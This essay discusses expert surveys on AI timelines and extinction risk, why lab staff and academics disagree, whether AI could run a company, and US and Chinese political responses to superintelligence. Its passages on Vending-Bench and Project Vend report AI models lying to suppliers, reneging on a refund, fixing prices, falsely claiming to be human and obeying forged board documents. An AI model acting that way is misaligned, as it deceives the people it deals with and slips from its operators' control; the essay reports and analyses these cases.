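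The surveys ask when there will be "high-level machine intelligence". According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, this means that unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should consider whether machines could do the work, and not whether anyone would use them for it. Another question asks when machines could fully automate every occupation. Respondents gave these dates for a 50% chance of each:

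| Edition | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates in the last two columns ought to be about the same, because occupations are made up of tasks and a machine that can do every task better than people can do every job. Yet in the latest edition the second date is 56 years later than the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the even larger gap in 2023 as an example of how much wording can change experts' answers. For the first question, respondents were told to ignore tasks for which being human matters in itself, such as serving on a jury, and that may explain part of the difference. People may also find it easier to imagine a machine that can do "every task" than one that replaces surgeons, plumbers and themselves.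 According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

No single date deserves much weight, because an executive could cite the same survey for 2042 to sound urgent or for 2098 to reassure staff. The change between editions is more informative, since the wording stayed almost the same. In 2016, respondents expected machines to be able to do every task by 2061. By the end of 2024, respondents expected this by 2042, 19 years earlier. Most of that shift happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between them, but AI Impacts also widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, so some of the change might come from asking different people.

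AI Impacts also asks when AI could do the job of an AI researcher. In 2023 respondents skipped this more than any other standard question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys. Still, 90% of the people who saw the question answered it, compared with an average of 96% for the others, so very few can have skipped it because they didn't want to know the answer. Some may have found it hard.

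Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI research may well be automated before most other work. Researchers work on computers, and the success of an experiment is often easy to measure. AI companies also know more about their own jobs than about anyone else's, and have the most to gain commercially from automating them. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Jack Clark put a 60% chance on an AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028. That is 14 years before the survey's date for machines that can do every task, but both forecasts could be right if AI research is automated long before physical jobs such as plumbing.

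Respondents to the latest survey were also more worried. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, Portfolio reports. Just over half put the chance at 10% or more, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so the results don't show how many respondents expect people to die and how many expect them to live on without control.

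Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in one of the surveys and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the questions leave out how AI would cause extinction, how capable it would be and when this would happen. He is right that an estimate is hard to interpret without a mechanism. Grace replies that it is worth knowing whether most researchers think the risk is real. Her survey can show this even if the percentages are guesses.

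A better reason to doubt the survey is that worried people might be more likely to respond. Grace has checked this in several ways. The invitation describes the subject as the future of AI and doesn't mention risk, AI Impacts pays people to take part, and about 95% of those who start the survey finish it. She also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023 their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's. People who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to answer a survey because of it, so the result probably isn't due to worried people responding more.

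Portfolio cites another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering an open-ended question. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI will make false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of respondents chose faster than today and 34% chose slower.

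The surveys make it hard to compare researchers at frontier companies with everyone else. AI Impacts finds people to survey through conferences where these companies publish less than they used to, so their staff are probably underrepresented, and the results mainly reflect the views of the rest of the field.

A newer poll suggests that parts of the field have moved further, but it is much weaker evidence. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online, and 26.2% said that recursive self-improvement already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. The poll's definition is looser than Anthropic's, requiring only that a system help create a better version of itself, which can repeat the process with little human intervention.

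### Why laboratories and universities disagree

The interviews suggest that laboratory staff don't play down the prospect of being replaced, the opposite of what motivated reasoning would predict. They talk about it at work, see few obstacles to it and regard it as dangerous. Portfolio reports that the median member of one large panel of AI experts expects far less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do.

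But the prediction may be wrong about what staff have to gain. Suppose a researcher earns $500,000 a year and owns $3 million of her employer's stock. If automating research doubled the company's value, she would gain $3 million, or six years' pay. She might be sorry to lose her job, but she would have no financial reason to deny that it would happen. A professor with no stock would face competition from automation without any financial gain. Self-interest could therefore explain both why laboratory staff believe in automated research, which would make them rich, and why academics doubt it, since it would make them less important.

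Financial interest, however, can't explain why the laboratory staff are afraid. An employee's stock gains value when people believe AI will soon be powerful, but it would be worth nothing if AI killed everyone. An employee thinking only of money would be enthusiastic about AI's power and relaxed about its dangers.

Some of the more sceptical interviewees thought laboratories had an incentive to exaggerate because they depend on investors. This explains company announcements better than it explains what staff say anonymously to an interviewer. Coxon described the opposite problem in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible", though he had heard the same people express fear in private. He was criticising his former employers, and no one can check private conversations,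 but his account fits with the anonymous interviews. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind gave perhaps the most helpful answer to the charge of marketing in an interview described by a Czech news report, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. She invited people to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

Selection is a simpler explanation. Laboratory staff told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities to join frontier companies. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new machine-learning graduates, 200 believe that AI will soon do its own research. If 20% of the believers and 5% of the others join laboratories, the laboratories will get 40 of each. Half of their recruits will be believers, compared with about 17% of the graduates who went elsewhere, although nobody has changed their mind or seen new evidence.

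Selection probably explains a good deal, but laboratory staff also use models before the public does and remember how much worse the earlier ones were. A former laboratory researcher said that people inside the companies could recall objections others had raised two and four years earlier, which "just turned out to be false". Selective memory may be part of this account, since people remember their opponents' mistakes better than their own. The account would be more convincing if someone had written down the forecasts in advance.

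A laboratory researcher told Field and colleagues in August or September 2025 that he or she assumed, for planning purposes, that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every four months. Reaching tasks that take a person 40 hours might need another five doublings, which would take until spring 2027. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says that by September 2026 Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at a 40-hour horizon. Anthropic was assessing its own model and may not have measured it in the way the researcher had in mind. Still, the researcher's forecast looks, if anything, too cautious.

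The wider field's forecasts have also moved towards the laboratories' position. Thousands of outsiders have brought their dates forward by 19 years, which would be odd if insiders believed in rapid progress only because of who joined the companies or how they were paid. Outsiders might have been influenced by the excitement, but they have also seen AI systems do things sooner than they expected.

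The remaining explanation is that people come to agree with those around them. One laboratory researcher said the company's leaders raised worries about AI improving itself and encouraged staff to discuss them. Another said that in a university "you can't talk about this" for fear of losing funding, and a PhD student thought academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem uninformed. Academics may therefore keep quiet about a possibility they take seriously. Laboratory employees may repeat one they haven't thought through. The views of seven laboratory researchers who agree aren't necessarily independent, because they may have got the idea from the same meeting.

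The professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away. Grace's 2023 survey suggests otherwise. According to AI Impacts, respondents who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others did, and their median estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment were higher. Asia is much larger than China and many of these respondents now work elsewhere, so the professor could still be right, but a survey of thousands is a better guide than one person's experience on social media.

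The best explanations seem to be that people who already believe in rapid progress join the laboratories, and that people in the laboratories see more of that progress than anyone else does. These two effects can reinforce each other.

### What staff believe about their own part

Self-interest may affect what staff at AI labs think they should do about the danger from AI more than whether they admit it exists. Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's models safe, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, the Los Angeles Times reports.

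The nonprofit Palisade Research asked laboratory staff why they stay, and has published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Smartmania reports him saying that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Palisade acknowledges that its sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and safety researchers are overrepresented.

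Nanda's reason is a good one if it's true. If his work lowered the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save, on average, 800,000 of the eight billion people alive, far more than most people could save in any other job. But his work might also make his employer's products more trusted and help it attract talented staff, which could speed up the race and raise the risk by just as much. Nobody can measure either effect, so a researcher who wants to keep an interesting, well-paid job can believe that the benefit is larger without being proved wrong.

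Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half. According to Smartmania, he thinks companies overstate how much the race is a coordination problem and that they could stop on their own. If he's right, employees can't excuse their work by pointing to their rivals.

It is harder to tell whether self-interest shapes researchers' views on regulation. Two laboratory researchers told Field and colleagues that they had doubts about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One thought fixed limits could block useful progress and would look silly in hindsight, and the other thought checking compliance would be "a nightmare". Both arguments would suit their employers. But a forecaster at a nonprofit was also sceptical, arguing that the more precisely someone defines a limit, the less well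 it matches the danger. Almost all the participants also favoured making companies disclose more, which might not suit the companies.

Staff also tend to describe automation in a way that flatters them. Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI had made them roughly four times as productive, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers likely to be too high. A researcher who reports a fourfold gain doesn't seem to be denying that AI could do her job, but she is still describing herself as the one doing the work, with AI as a very good tool. Her output per hour could look higher than ever even if she were later needed for only an hour a week.

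## Whether AI could do a chief executive's job

Some AI company leaders say AI will take their own jobs too. In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman how to reorganise a company around AI. Altman said "shame on me if OpenAI is not the first big company" with an AI chief executive. Cowen assumed he meant only parts of the company, but Altman said he meant "the whole thing."

In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman said that, partly as a planning exercise, he asks what would have to happen for an AI to run OpenAI much better than he does, and then looks for the obstacles. He expected AI to run most of a sizeable division within a few years. He also thought AI would make good decisions well before employees and the public felt comfortable with it, and he imagined keeping the public side of the job while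 the AI worked out what to do.

Altman was less confident about particular tasks. Cowen asked how OpenAI's managers would get to know Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates before doing business there. Altman said they would bring in experts, and that he'd be surprised if GPT-6, then unreleased, could replace those experts. He also said OpenAI was "very far" from having AI agents sort out most of its internal messages, though he blamed a lack of effort rather than weak models. Chief executives spend much of their time on messages and judging unfamiliar people, so an AI that couldn't do either wouldn't be ready to replace him.

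In February 2026, Sam Altman told *Forbes* that he "would never stand in the way" of an AI taking over OpenAI's leadership, Agarwal reports. That month he told a summit in New Delhi that superintelligence would at some point do a chief executive's job better than "any executive, certainly me". Angelo's *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI* (2026) reports that he said early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

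By July Altman was saying that people "don't really want an AI CEO", because they want to know who is responsible for a company's decisions. He had already told Cowen that society would be slow to accept the idea, though The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* presents his July position as a reversal. His statements about AI's ability changed more. In October he had expected AI to make good decisions soon, but now he said that AIs "seem to really deeply struggle with" a kind of judgement that people are very good at. He also said AI couldn't yet replicate his daily conversations with staff and users, according to Infobae's *Sería una vergüenza si OpenAI no se convierte en la primera gran…* (2026).

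Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, told the BBC in November 2025 that a chief executive's work is "maybe one of the easier things for an AI to do one day". NDTV's *CEO Role 'One Of The Easier Things' AI Will Play* (2025) quotes the full sentence. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Google’s Sundar Pichai says the job of CEO is one of the…* (2025) changed "one day" to "soon", which makes his remark sound like a forecast when he was vague about the timing.

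Satya Nadella of Microsoft disagreed, calling the idea of AI running companies "sort of too far-fetched for me", according to a column by Tim Higgins in Mint. Nadella expects stunning levels of automation within five or ten years, but he describes people handing tasks to AI, which reports back at the end of the day and asks for more guidance.

These forecasts fit what each company sells. Customers who believe AI could run Google will easily believe it can run a call centre. Microsoft sells AI to office workers as an assistant called Copilot, so Nadella has reason to describe a future that still has office workers. The remarks also didn't put the executives' jobs at risk, since no board was about to act on them.

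### What a founder would keep

A founder with most of the shareholder votes can give up the job of chief executive and still control the company. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and can dismiss whoever holds the job. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human. An AI chief executive of a Delaware company would therefore answer to people the founder had chosen, and the founder could take the job back through them.

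Pichai is a hired manager, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of Alphabet's votes. If they decided that an AI could do better, he would lose his job while they kept control of the company. He is already very rich, though, so losing the job wouldn't hurt him much.

Altman has only an indirect stake in OpenAI, so he could hand his job to an AI but couldn't take it back without the board's agreement. His employees' protests helped bring him back in 2023, but he couldn't count on their support again if they preferred the AI.

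Even a founder with all the votes, who keeps the legal right to dismiss an AI chief executive, could find that doing so had become too expensive. Suppose a company earns $12 billion a year under an AI and would earn $10 billion under a person. Dismissing the AI in its first year would cost the founder $2 billion a year. Over the next five years, the managers who understood the business retire or leave, and nobody trains successors. The company would now earn only $6 billion a year under a person, so dismissing the AI would cost the founder $6 billion a year.

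The directors would also depend on the AI for information. A board that meets every two months learns about the company mostly from papers that the chief executive's staff prepare. Human chief executives already use their control over this information to get their way, and directors discover it partly because other managers tell them. If AI did those managers' jobs as well, the directors would have fewer people to ask.

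### What chief executives told pollsters

In July 2023 the online education company edX and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 800 American executives, including more than 500 chief executives, and 800 other office workers. Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* describes the fieldwork. Forty-nine percent of the chief executives thought most or all of their role "should" be automated or replaced by AI, a result that made headlines.

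Some reports of the edX survey used "could" rather than "should", which would make the CEOs' answer a forecast and not a wish. Royle's *Nearly half of CEOs believe that AI not only could—but should* (2023) used both words. But Becker's Hospital Review's *49% of CEOs say their role should be automated* and HRD's *Leaders are faced with an important decision* use "should", as does the headline of BenefitsPRO's *Nearly half of CEOs believe their jobs should be replaced by AI* (2023), so "should" seems to be edX's word. BenefitsPRO reports that only 20% of ordinary workers believed AI "could" replace most or all of their role. Comparing that 20% with the 49% of CEOs is a mistake, because a worker might think AI could do her job and hate the idea.

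Half of America's chief executives are unlikely to have wanted to lose their jobs. *CEOs Don't Need to be AI Experts* (2023) points out that edX didn't specify which parts of the role AI should replace. A chief executive who spends most of her week on reports, email and scheduling might want AI to do "most" of her role so she can concentrate on the rest. Andy Morgan, who ran edX's business division, read the answers that way. He told Royle that "CEOs aren't going anywhere" and that AI could free up time for leadership.

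Later surveys covered a different danger, that chief executives might lose their jobs for handling AI badly. For its *Global AI Confessions Report* (2025), the software company Dataiku commissioned the Harris Poll to survey more than 500 chief executives in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Of these, 74% said they risked losing their jobs within two years if they failed to deliver measurable gains from AI.

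The next edition covered 900 chief executives worldwide. Some news reports give the figure as 78% and others as 80%. Both numbers appear in Dataiku's press release, *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job*, and they may come from different questions. The 78% in the headline concerns the executives' jobs and their companies' future together, while the first bullet point says that 80% think their job is at risk "if AI fails by 2026". Neither figure shows that fear has grown since 2025, because Dataiku changed both the countries surveyed and the wording.

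In Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2026), 87% of chief executives said they would stake their job on delivering results from AI. 34% wouldn't let AI make decisions without human approval, but presumably most of the others would allow it for at least some decisions. Confidence in deploying AI agents at scale had fallen from 41% to 31%, according to the press release. Chief executives seem more pressured to delegate to AI than confident that it will work.

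The Boston Consulting Group's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) covers larger companies, with revenue of at least $100 million. It surveyed 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives. Half of the chief executives said they believed their "job stability depends on getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026", compared with Dataiku's 80%. The gap may come from the sample, the wording ("depends on" is arguably stronger than "at risk") or both.

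These answers are about being fired by a board and probably replaced by another human. That fear gives chief executives a personal reason to adopt AI even when their companies have little to gain. Suppose an AI project costs $100 million and should bring in $80 million, so the company can expect to lose $20 million. If the project cuts the chief executive's chance of dismissal from 30% to 10%, and keeping her job is worth $30 million to her, she can still expect to gain $6 million. BCG found that 94% of organisations would keep investing even if AI didn't pay off within a year. Many may simply be patient, but they would also keep investing if their leaders were afraid to stop.

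BCG also asked executives to name their three biggest worries about AI. The second most common was "lack of control or understanding of AI decisions", which 41% chose, down seven percentage points from 2025. These executives were probably thinking of an unexplained loan refusal or a chatbot that insults customers, not of humanity losing control. Still, the worry became less common while companies were planning to double the share of revenue they spend on AI.

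The best-known poll about extinction comes from Yale's June 2023 summit for chief executives. CNN reported that 34% of the 119 respondents thought AI had the potential to destroy humanity within ten years and another 8% within five. The remaining 58% said it could never happen and they were "not worried". Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could still say that AI has the "potential" to destroy humanity, so the result can't be compared with AI researchers' estimates of 5% or 10%. In a separate question, 58% said that talk of an AI catastrophe wasn't overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16% thought that AI could never destroy humanity and that talk of a catastrophe wasn't overstated. They may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind, or they may not have thought about it for long.

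Apart from Yale, the sponsors all make money from AI. edX sells courses that teach people to use it, Dataiku sells AI software and BCG advises companies on it. A headline about how chief executives could lose their jobs over AI is good advertising for all three. BCG also sorts chief executives into "Followers", "Pragmatists" and "Trailblazers", partly by how much they invest in AI and how confident they are that it will pay off. It then presents Trailblazers' investment and confidence as an example to others, which is circular because BCG used those traits to define the group.

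### AI in charge of a business

*AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), a *Harvard Business Review* article by Hamza Mudassir and colleagues, describes an early experiment at Cambridge that tested what happens when AI makes the decisions. The researchers built a simulation of the American car industry in which players design cars, set prices and respond to the market. Each player tries to raise the company's value without being fired by a virtual board. The 344 human players were students and senior executives from a bank, and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, played the same game.

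GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, including product design and cost control, but the virtual board fired it sooner than it fired the best students. GPT-4o optimised for current conditions and coped badly when a shock, such as the collapse in demand during the Covid-19 pandemic, changed them. Some of the executives made the same mistake, while the best students had kept more room to adapt.

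The game suited GPT-4o because it presented the market as numbers that followed fixed formulas, and nobody in it lied, resigned or asked for a favour. It also required relatively few decisions, so GPT-4o didn't have to keep track of months of its own work.

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, designed Vending-Bench to measure that kind of persistence. An AI runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the cash. In the February 2025 paper introducing the test, Andon's founders wrote that language models "often fail to maintain coherent performance over longer time horizons", as quoted by Mint.

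The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average over five attempts. A person who tried it once finished with $844. But in its worst attempt, Claude ended with less money than it started with. In one attempt, it wrongly concluded that the business had failed and tried to close it. When the daily fee continued, Claude reported it to the FBI as a financial crime.

An average hides this problem. The owner of a thousand vending machines can tolerate a few AI managers that fail badly, because the others will make up for them. A company has only one chief executive at a time, so its shareholders should care much more about the worst attempt. Elon Musk joked about running many machines after xAI's Grok 4 did well on the test in 2025. "We just need a million vending machines," he said, to pay for the chips that train AI.

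Andon then released a harder test, Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or try to cheat. Google's Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into about $5,500 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Both were far below the $60,000 or more that Andon estimated a good strategy could earn. Scores were rising quickly, so later models may have closed much of that gap.

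The failures also changed. Claude Opus 4.6 seldom lost track of its business, but it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, and it lied to suppliers to get better prices. In a version with several competing machines, it agreed with its rivals to keep prices high. Andon had told the AI to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so it was following instructions. A human chief executive with the same instructions would know that price-fixing is a crime that could send him to prison. The AI may also have realised that it was in a simulation, in which case its behaviour is a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

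Anthropic and Andon also tested Claude in a real shop. In spring 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order dangerous goods, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, Claude replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let staff, who were nearly all of its customers, talk it into discounts. At one point it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claude to run the shop.

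For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools and appointed an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash to supervise the AI shopkeeper. The business mostly stopped losing money, and the number of discounts fell by about 80%. But Seymour Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic credited the improvement less to Seymour Cash than to the new tools and to procedures that made the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. Seymour Cash added little, perhaps because it came from the same family of models as the shopkeeper and tended to make the same mistakes.

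Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* put the system under more pressure when they tried it in their newsroom in late 2025. They persuaded the shopkeeper to give its stock away and to buy a PlayStation for "marketing". After Seymour Cash stepped in to restore prices, the journalists produced forged documents in which the board suspended Seymour's authority. Both AIs accepted this, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

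Investigative reporters had set out to break that shop for fun, which most human shopkeepers don't have to deal with. But a chief executive faces people with much more to gain from misleading her, including suppliers, rivals, ambitious deputies and fraudsters.

### How a board could tell

These tests give some support to both sets of Altman's remarks. GPT-4o's results in the car game fit his October view that AI would soon be good at making decisions, at least when the goal is clear and the information is reliable. The shop's troubles fit his July remarks about judgement and trust, because the AI could set a price but couldn't tell which of the people talking to it were trying to cheat it.

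His point about responsibility would hold even if AI passed every test. The chief executive of a company listed in the United States personally certifies its accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A court can't imprison an AI, and fining it would only punish the shareholders. A company could keep a person in the post to sign the accounts while an AI made the decisions, but few people would want the job if they could go to prison for decisions they hadn't made. A person who checked every decision carefully would be running the company again.

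None of these experiments closely resembles running a company like Google, where a decision to build a data centre or buy a competitor can take ten years to prove right or wrong. A board could ask an AI to record what it would do before each big decision and see later who had been right. Suppose the AI and the chief executive disagree ten times a year, and the board can eventually settle half of those cases. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the board would need about 190 settled cases to be reasonably sure of showing that it was better. That would take nearly 40 years, and both the AI and the chief executive would have been replaced long before then.

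Boards could test AI much faster on decisions that companies make thousands of times, such as setting prices or choosing which customers to call, than on a chief executive's decisions. That is a reason to expect AI to replace middle managers' judgement before the chief executive's. In a 2025 survey by BCG and *MIT Sloan Management Review*, 10% of organisations said their AI systems had substantial decision-making authority, and 35% expected this within three years. AI may already be making most lower-level decisions by the time a board considers it for the top job.

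## How political leaders respond to superintelligence

The president of the United States publicly expresses much less worry about superintelligence than many of the people building it. One might expect presidents and party leaders to worry more than founders, because a ruler who loses power may lose his fortune and his freedom with it, whereas a chief executive who loses his job to AI can still be rich.

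Leaders who saw AI as a threat to their own power would hold it back at home. Those who saw it as a tool would want it quickly and want it to be loyal to them. Those who saw it mainly as a prize would push their own countries' companies to move faster and try to limit their rivals' access to chips.

### Trump and the race with China

In September 2026, the month Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Donald Trump phoned Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes Trump as saying over the speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Axios reported that he also said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according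 to the Associated Press.

In November Trump's party lost both houses of Congress, as CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) recounts, and he sounded more flexible. He told interviewer Ross Douthat that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave America in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He also said he would "absolutely" work with Democrats on AI safety. But the guardrails he accepts are mostly ones that haven't been written yet. In December 2025 he had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, as Lautier points out in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*.

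Douthat reminded Trump that some industry leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10%. He answered that the risk was "not nearly as real" as people say, and that China would build the technology anyway, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). Trump thought China was a year behind.

If Trump means this, he has less reason to want an agreement than the founder in the earlier example, who would have stopped if his rivals did. Suppose he thinks there is no chance of catastrophe whoever builds superintelligence, and values a Chinese success at only 1. Building is then worth 7 to him. Abstaining is worth 1.5 if China is 90% likely to go ahead, and 6 if China is certain to stop. He builds either way, so he wouldn't want a treaty even if Beijing kept it. With these numbers, he would want one only if he put the risk of catastrophe above about 14%.

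Trump does believe in controlling the people who own AI. Asked who would manage the risk, he named the Justice Department. He said officials had called somebody who was "doing something bad with AI" and told him to get ready for jail, and he agreed with Douthat that this was the head of one of the big companies. He gave no name, and nobody has confirmed the story. If it's true, it suggests that a president can frighten a founder more easily than the reverse. Threatening founders with prosecution would help only while they control the AI, because prosecutors can't threaten a system that its makers can't switch off.

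### What the White House Accord binds anyone to

On September 29, Trump and six technology leaders signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* lists the six as Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing".

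The title is misleading because American officials usually use "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI in general, not systems that far exceed the best humans. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. An ordinary chatbot is now "SI" in government documents, though the order also called for a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

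The companies promised four layers of checks. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check them independently. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

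No law requires any of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the signatories accepted only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law eventually. Business Standard notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or a single method of testing. The four layers don't set a level of danger at which a company must stop training, or oblige anyone to tell the government or the public what an auditor finds. Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most informative evidence before publishing METR's assessment. A company could do the same with an auditor's report without breaking the accord.

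The promises may still have some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers, so it might act against one that falsely claimed to have had an audit. An independent committee could also give a worried engineer someone to complain to. But a voluntary agreement works best on companies that already planned to behave well, and rivals can't easily tell who is keeping it.

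The accord fits Trump's public view that the danger is manageable. It requires almost nothing of him, slows nobody down and leaves responsibility with the companies. It also gives him something to show voters. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that voters have been pressing lawmakers to curb AI because they fear for their jobs.

### The Super Intelligence Force

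Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in the technology industry. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, the other leading members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research, and the director of the federal personnel office, who was formerly a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

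The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The report is therefore due in early February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force will also examine how companies report hacks and other AI incidents, using powers the government already has.

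Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help America deal with the other risks. This argument is reasonable when the risk is an enemy's weapons, because a country with better AI can probably defend itself better. It works poorly for loss of control, because building an uncontrollable superintelligence first doesn't give a country more time to work out how to control it.

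Trump told the force to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans' interests. Those aims could conflict if the safe choice is slower. Clayton reports to Trump, who has already said which aim he prefers.

### Members of Congress and a governor

Some members of Congress want to stop superintelligence. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules were in place, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. After Alexandr Wang warned in November about losing control, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that reining in the frontier laboratories should be Congress's "top priority" and couldn't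 wait until 2027.

Ansari and Sanders both relied on scientists and insiders. Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Hinton had recently warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Democrats won both houses in November, but Trump could veto a ban, and overriding him would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Supporters would also have to convince many Democrats. A law requiring companies to report incidents or accept outside audits seems more likely, since Trump has said he is open to guardrails and the companies have already promised the audits.

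Sanders told the new Democratic majority, in one sentence, to stop "the greed of the Big Tech oligarchs" and to ban superintelligence. OpenAI's founders had also feared both the technology and its owners, but they wanted to choose a better owner, whereas Sanders wants no one to own it. A ban would take no power from him and would hurt companies his voters dislike, so his position is as convenient for him as Trump's is for Trump, though that doesn't make him insincere.

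Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, who may run for president in 2028, said that in the Book of Genesis God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents", Mills reports. This religious argument clearly rejects AI succession and handover, and it may reach people who would never read a paper on alignment. It doesn't settle which humans should control AI, because it is compatible with a dictator commanding a robot army. Moore didn't say he expected machines to take over, so his remark isn't evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is.

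### What "controllable" means in China

China has had binding rules for chatbots since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect, although Trump told Douthat that the country has no guardrails. The Measures forbid content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, and they require services that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard for testing compliance, companies must keep a bank of questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

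These rules protect the Communist Party from what a chatbot might tell people, but a system could obey all of them and still be planning to escape its operators' control. A government that worried only about staying in power would start with rules like these.

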